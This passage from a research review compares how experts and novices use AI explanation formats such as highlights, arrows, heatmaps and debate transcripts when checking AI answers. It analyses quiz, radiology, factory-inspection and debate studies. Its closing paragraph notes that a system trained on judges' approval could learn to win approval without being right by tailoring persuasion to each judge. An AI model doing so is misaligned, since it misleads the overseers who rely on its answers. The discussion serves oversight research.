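- evidence, meaning the passages that had matched the question
- highlights on the words that had produced the match

They switched each kind on or off at random for every question, which made eight combinations. Each player could therefore be compared with himself.

The researchers recruited 40 experts from an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped people who answered very few questions, which left 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600.

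Evidence and highlights improved accuracy in both groups, but highlights were the most helpful format for experts and evidence was the most helpful for novices. Experts gained more from highlights and evidence together than the separate gains would predict, but novices did not. For novices, adding the list of guesses to the evidence made the evidence less useful. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experienced players know when they can safely glance away from the question, and that novices may have had too much to read. Experts depended less on the help overall, perhaps because they trusted their own guesses.

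More worryingly, novices who had help answered about as early as experts, although they were still less accurate. Without help, novices waited much longer than experts before answering. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much and were worse than experts at ignoring its bad suggestions.

Experts could misread the program's evidence too. On one question the program correctly guessed Copernicus, and its evidence mentioned that the preface to his book "was not actually by him." Three experts rejected the guess and gave another answer. But on a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while no expert without the evidence did so before 72% had appeared.

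The ranking of the formats is tentative. The experts competed against one another in real time, while each novice played alone with the computer. Competition rewards early answers and may also change which kind of help a player has time to use, so it could partly explain the difference between the groups. Feng and Boyd-Graber also fitted a separate statistical model to each group and didn't test the interaction between format and expertise.

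The novice results also rest on few answers, with 600 spread over eight combinations, or about 75 for each. If novices were right about 60% of the time, a comparison between one combination and no help would have a standard error of roughly eight percentage points, and a gain would have to be about 22 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The researchers adjusted for the player and the question, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Evidence could still have beaten highlights for novices by chance.

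The ranking could also understate the harm from overtrust, making a format look better for novices than it was in play. The models controlled for when a player answered, so they estimated each format's effect on accuracy among answers given at the same point. If highlights led novices to answer too soon, the resulting mistakes would count against early answering rather than against highlights.

### X-rays with advice that was always right

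*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared groups that were much closer in expertise. The experts were 106 radiologists, and the novices were 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. All of them worked in the United States or Canada.

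Each participant reviewed eight patient cases, each with a short clinical history, an X-ray, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all of the advice, including the arrows, so the study tested a format an AI system might use but did not test an AI system.

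Gaube and colleagues left two cases out of the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and gave the arrows nothing to point at, and the other because of a technical fault. On the remaining six, the arrows raised the accuracy of the novices, who were non-radiologists, by 5.66 percentage points, a significant effect (p = .042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41 points, which was not significant (p = .120).

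That is true of each group separately, but it doesn't show that the arrows helped one group more than the other. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for the novices' gain and 2.2 for the radiologists'. The gains differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, which gives a p-value of roughly .5, so the data are quite compatible with the arrows helping both groups equally. The researchers' model included an interaction between the arrows and the supposed source of the advice, but none between the arrows and expertise.

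They offer two explanations for the radiologists' smaller gain. Radiologists may have already been so accurate that they had little room to improve, or they may be able to tell where to look from a written diagnosis alone. The arrows seem to have helped radiologists substantially on the hardest case, which favors the first explanation, but this is only one case.

Novices with the arrows and the AI label reached 86.8%, while radiologists who had no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague reached 88.0%. A hospital without a radiologist on the night shift might find this result encouraging, and Gaube and colleagues mention night and weekend shifts as an obvious use.

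The result is hard to interpret because every piece of advice was correct. The researchers counted participants as accurate when they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, fully or with a small change, so the deference baseline was 100%. A physician who accepted everything without opening the X-ray would have scored higher than both groups. In the accuracy formula, the share of right answers was 1, so accuracy equaled the rate at which physicians accepted right advice. Arrows would raise that rate if they helped physicians check the diagnosis, but also if they only made the advice look more authoritative.

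Gaube and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to test an ideal system that almost never fails, and because they feared that a wrong suggestion among only eight cases would make participants give up on the advice. They also acknowledge the risk from wrong advice, which physicians often failed to reject in the team's earlier experiment with the same cases.

The arrows hardly changed confidence in either group, though physicians might be expected to feel surer of a diagnosis if the arrows had helped them verify it for themselves. The arrows also seem to have mattered less when participants believed the advice came from AI. Across both groups, they multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice had a human name on it and by about 1.3 when it was labeled as AI. This difference wasn't significant either (p = .139), but it is a reason not to assume that annotations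 from a trusted colleague and from a machine have the same effect.

### What happens when some of the advice is wrong

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave 113 radiologists in the United States a real AI system that made real mistakes. The radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and said whether each showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw the system's score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. Half of the radiologists also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the regions that most influenced the score.

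| Radiologists | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, rose by a significant 4.7 points. But the first two rows suggest that the heatmap made radiologists more willing to agree with the system whether or not it was right. An experiment with only correct advice, such as that of Gaube and colleagues, would have shown the result in the first row but not the second.

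The drop in the second row is uncertain. The system's published rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, with two missed lesions and three false alarms, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The heatmap did not make radiologists miss more lesions. They found 90.4% of them both with and without it, against 71.4% for the system alone. The gain in balanced accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, which is an improvement for patients but not evidence that radiologists had become better at catching the system's mistakes.

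Explanations may also help less when people have more reason to distrust the system. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on diagnosing hospital patients, where explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suspect the effect was small because participants had also seen explanations from a deliberately biased system, which could have made them wary of the sound ones.

The lesion experiment had no untrained group. Senoner and colleagues thought people without medical training could hardly do the task, because healthy chests look so different from one another. They used circuit boards for the comparison with novices.

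### Circuit boards

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues asked workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The 48 workers in the final sample had been in the job for 13.8 years on average. All saw the AI system's quality score and a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. Half also got a heatmap showing where the system suspected a defect.

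The researchers then repeated the task online with people from Mechanical Turk. In the final sample, 288 of them saw either the score alone or the score with a heatmap. Together, the two experiments give results for experts and novices with both formats, separately for right and wrong AI verdicts.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Novices, score only | Novices, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
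| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The heatmap improved every figure for both groups. Unlike the radiologists, these judges became more likely to follow the system when it was right and more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. Greater willingness to accept the system's answers can't explain both changes. The heatmap didn't slow either group down. Workers took about five seconds per board in both conditions, and novices took about four and a half.

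#### Who gained more?

Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points for workers and 6.3 for novices. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so the two gains are indistinguishable in percentage points.

The heatmap helped the workers much more than the novices, with gains of about 1.2 and 0.5 on the log-odds scale. It removed about two-thirds of the workers' errors and a third of the novices'. Senoner and colleagues also ran regressions on the log-odds scale for each group, adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. Comparing those estimates gives a p-value between about .02 and .06 for the difference between the groups, depending on which characteristics the regressions include. This is suggestive evidence against the common assumption that explanations mainly help beginners.

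The AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which serves as the deference baseline. Novices with a heatmap were eight points below it, so most of them would have done better by copying every verdict. Workers with a heatmap slightly exceeded the baseline on average, and 73.1% of them beat it individually. Novices still benefited from the AI, since another group of 142 online participants scored only 72.4% without it.

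How much the heatmap narrowed the gap between novices and experienced workers depends on whether the workers had it too. Novices with the heatmap reached 87.6%, almost level with workers who had only the score (88.6%). Compared with novices who had only the score, that closes 86% of the gap. Workers who also had the heatmap reached 96.3%, and against that result the novices' improvement closes only 42% of the gap. A factory that could give the heatmap to only one group would still be better off giving it to its experienced workers.

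#### Why pointing was enough

The task suited novices unusually well. All faultless boards of one type look the same, and a picture of one was always on the screen. Once the heatmap had highlighted a corner of the board, a novice could compare that corner with the reference picture and see that a component was missing, without knowing what the component did.

A format that shows the judge where to look should help both groups when anyone can check what is there, but few written answers are like this. If a system highlights the doubtful sentence in an argument about contract law, a lawyer can consider whether it is true, but a novice may be no better able to judge it than before. When checking takes knowledge, the format may help only experts, which would widen the gap that oversight researchers want it to narrow. This is an inference from the task, since the researchers didn't vary how much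 knowledge a check required.

#### Cautions about the comparison

The system's published rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The figures for overruling its errors therefore describe many people's reactions to five images, and five other errors might have been harder to catch.

The groups differed in more than experience. The workers did the task on site for their normal wages, while the novices worked online in the United States for $5 and a possible bonus. Of the 861 people who started the online version, only half were in the final sample. Many failed the tutorial, ran out of time or approved every board. The novices who remained were probably more capable and careful than the average online worker, and the heatmap might have helped a less selected group to a different degree.

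Exclusions were uneven among the factory workers too. Six of the eight excluded workers were in the group without heatmaps, mostly because they ran out of time. This imbalance didn't create the effect, since the gain was 8.1 points with all eight included.

### Can help get in an expert's way?

Research on teaching gives reason to expect that some formats will harm experts. Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder advanced learners, which they call the expertise reversal effect. A beginner in algebra usually learns more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with the problem alone. But a student who already knows the method may learn less from the worked solution, because she has to read through steps she doesn't need and fit them to her own way of solving the problem.

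The usual explanation is that people can keep only a little new information in mind at once. Guidance saves a beginner from searching for the next step. An advanced learner already has the method in memory, so the same guidance is extra information to process.

An expert who checks an AI answer could run into the same problem. She may see at a glance that a diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms, but still have to work through ten numbered steps and a critique before giving her verdict. The extra text could slow her down or lead her to abandon a correct judgment.

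But lessons and verification tasks have different goals. Teachers measure what students can do later without the guidance, while verification researchers measure whether the judge is correct while the format is still on the screen. A student who copies a worked solution without thinking may learn nothing and still get the right answer. A format that makes the judge work hard might improve her skill over months but lower her accuracy now. The expertise reversal effect is therefore a reason to test formats on experts, but it doesn't predict the results.

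No format in the comparisons described here raised one group's accuracy while lowering the other's. Radiologists and factory workers both did better on average with the visual help. In the quiz, combining formats helped experts further but sometimes reduced the benefit for novices, perhaps because experts are quicker to see which parts they can skip.

However, these experiments may have been unlikely to produce a reversal, in which a format helps novices but hurts experts. In all of them, the researchers added something to a plain format that the judge could still see, so an expert who found the arrows or highlights useless could ignore them. Other formats replace the plain answer, for example when a developer trains a model to write longer and simpler solutions that a layperson can follow. A reversal seems more likely there because experts have no short version to go back to. Time would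 be worth measuring along with accuracy, because a format may slow experts down before it makes them less accurate.

### Debate and other formats from language models

Arrows and heatmaps point at part of an image, whereas critiques, debates and step-by-step solutions from language models contain arguments that a judge has to understand and weigh. The debate experiments with a hidden text can't show how these formats affect people with different training, because the experts differed from the novices only in having read a story.

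Carro and colleagues (October 2026) came closer to a real gap in knowledge, but they tested only non-experts. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from a false statement to the true one, and four did the reverse.

Their data allow a rough comparison between people who began with better and worse information. Before the debate, the researchers asked everyone a broader question about the topic, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft.

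| General belief at the start | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

People with a mistaken belief gained 24 points, and the better-informed group gained nine. Only two people in the better-informed group switched from the true statement to the false one. The groups are small, and a simple test of the difference between the gains gives a p-value of about .10. Judges who were less confident beforehand also seemed to gain around four points more than the rest, but that difference wasn't significant either.

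The first row is not a reliable forecast for experts. Knowing that supersonic aircraft exist does not make someone an aviation specialist, and 61.7% is far below expert accuracy. Carro and colleagues think that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, specialists would gain less from it because they would already know most of the facts. They might still benefit when a debater points out a flaw they had overlooked. They might also be harder to fool, or a confident falsehood might irritate them so that they stop reading. This experiment included no specialists, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

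They also tested whether a debate gives novices knowledge that is useful elsewhere. After reading a debate on one aspect of a topic, 89 people judged statements about a different aspect of it. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Debate may therefore have moved people slightly towards the truth on the question being debated without giving them much of an expert's knowledge.

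Before experts could act as judges in this experiment, a separate group of experts would have to correct the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA material, and no specialists verified them. One statement marked true in the key is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. An aviation historian might reject it because the ban covered only flights over land, and her answer would be marked wrong even though her reason was accurate.

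Other work on formats produced by language models has the same gap. Jain and colleagues tested none of their formats on trained fact-checkers, and Recchia and colleagues did not show their experts the same answers in a second format. Neither study can therefore show whether a written critique or a debate helps specialists more than laypeople.

### Giving each judge a different format

If experts and novices benefit from different formats, a system could give each group its own. Feng and Boyd-Graber go further and propose an interface that adapts. For example, it might show highlights only when the program's two best guesses have similar scores, so players have less to read the rest of the time. They also suggest using reinforcement learning to adjust features such as font sizes and highlighting, with players' performance as the reward. Li and colleagues' exam assistant adapted in a simpler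 way, by pitching its explanations at the level it expected of each user.

Tailoring by group is useful only if the groups have different best formats. In the factory experiment, both groups did better with the heatmap, so there was no reason to tailor, even if the workers gained more. The quiz results suggest tailoring might sometimes help, because experts did best with one kind of help and novices with another. As an invented example, suppose that highlights add six points for experts and five for novices, while evidence adds four for experts and nine for novices. With equal numbers of experts and novices, evidence is the better single choice, and tailoring would add two points for the experts and nothing for the novices. The real benefit could easily be this small, and an experiment would need a large sample to detect it.

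The system also has to identify who is an expert on each question. A job title is a poor guide, because a cardiologist asking about her lease is a novice. The system could instead estimate expertise from how well each person has judged similar answers, which would also account for differences between cardiologists.

Either way, the system needs to find out whether people's verdicts were right. Quizbowl reveals the answer after each question, so performance there can be used as a reward. In the cases that matter for oversight, the right answer may never become known, and a developer might be tempted to reward the system when the judge accepts its answer or rates the format as helpful. A system trained on that signal could learn which format each person finds most convincing. Wen and colleagues' experiments show that training for approval can teach a system to win approval without being right,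 even with one format for everyone, and a system that adapts to each judge would have more ways to do this.
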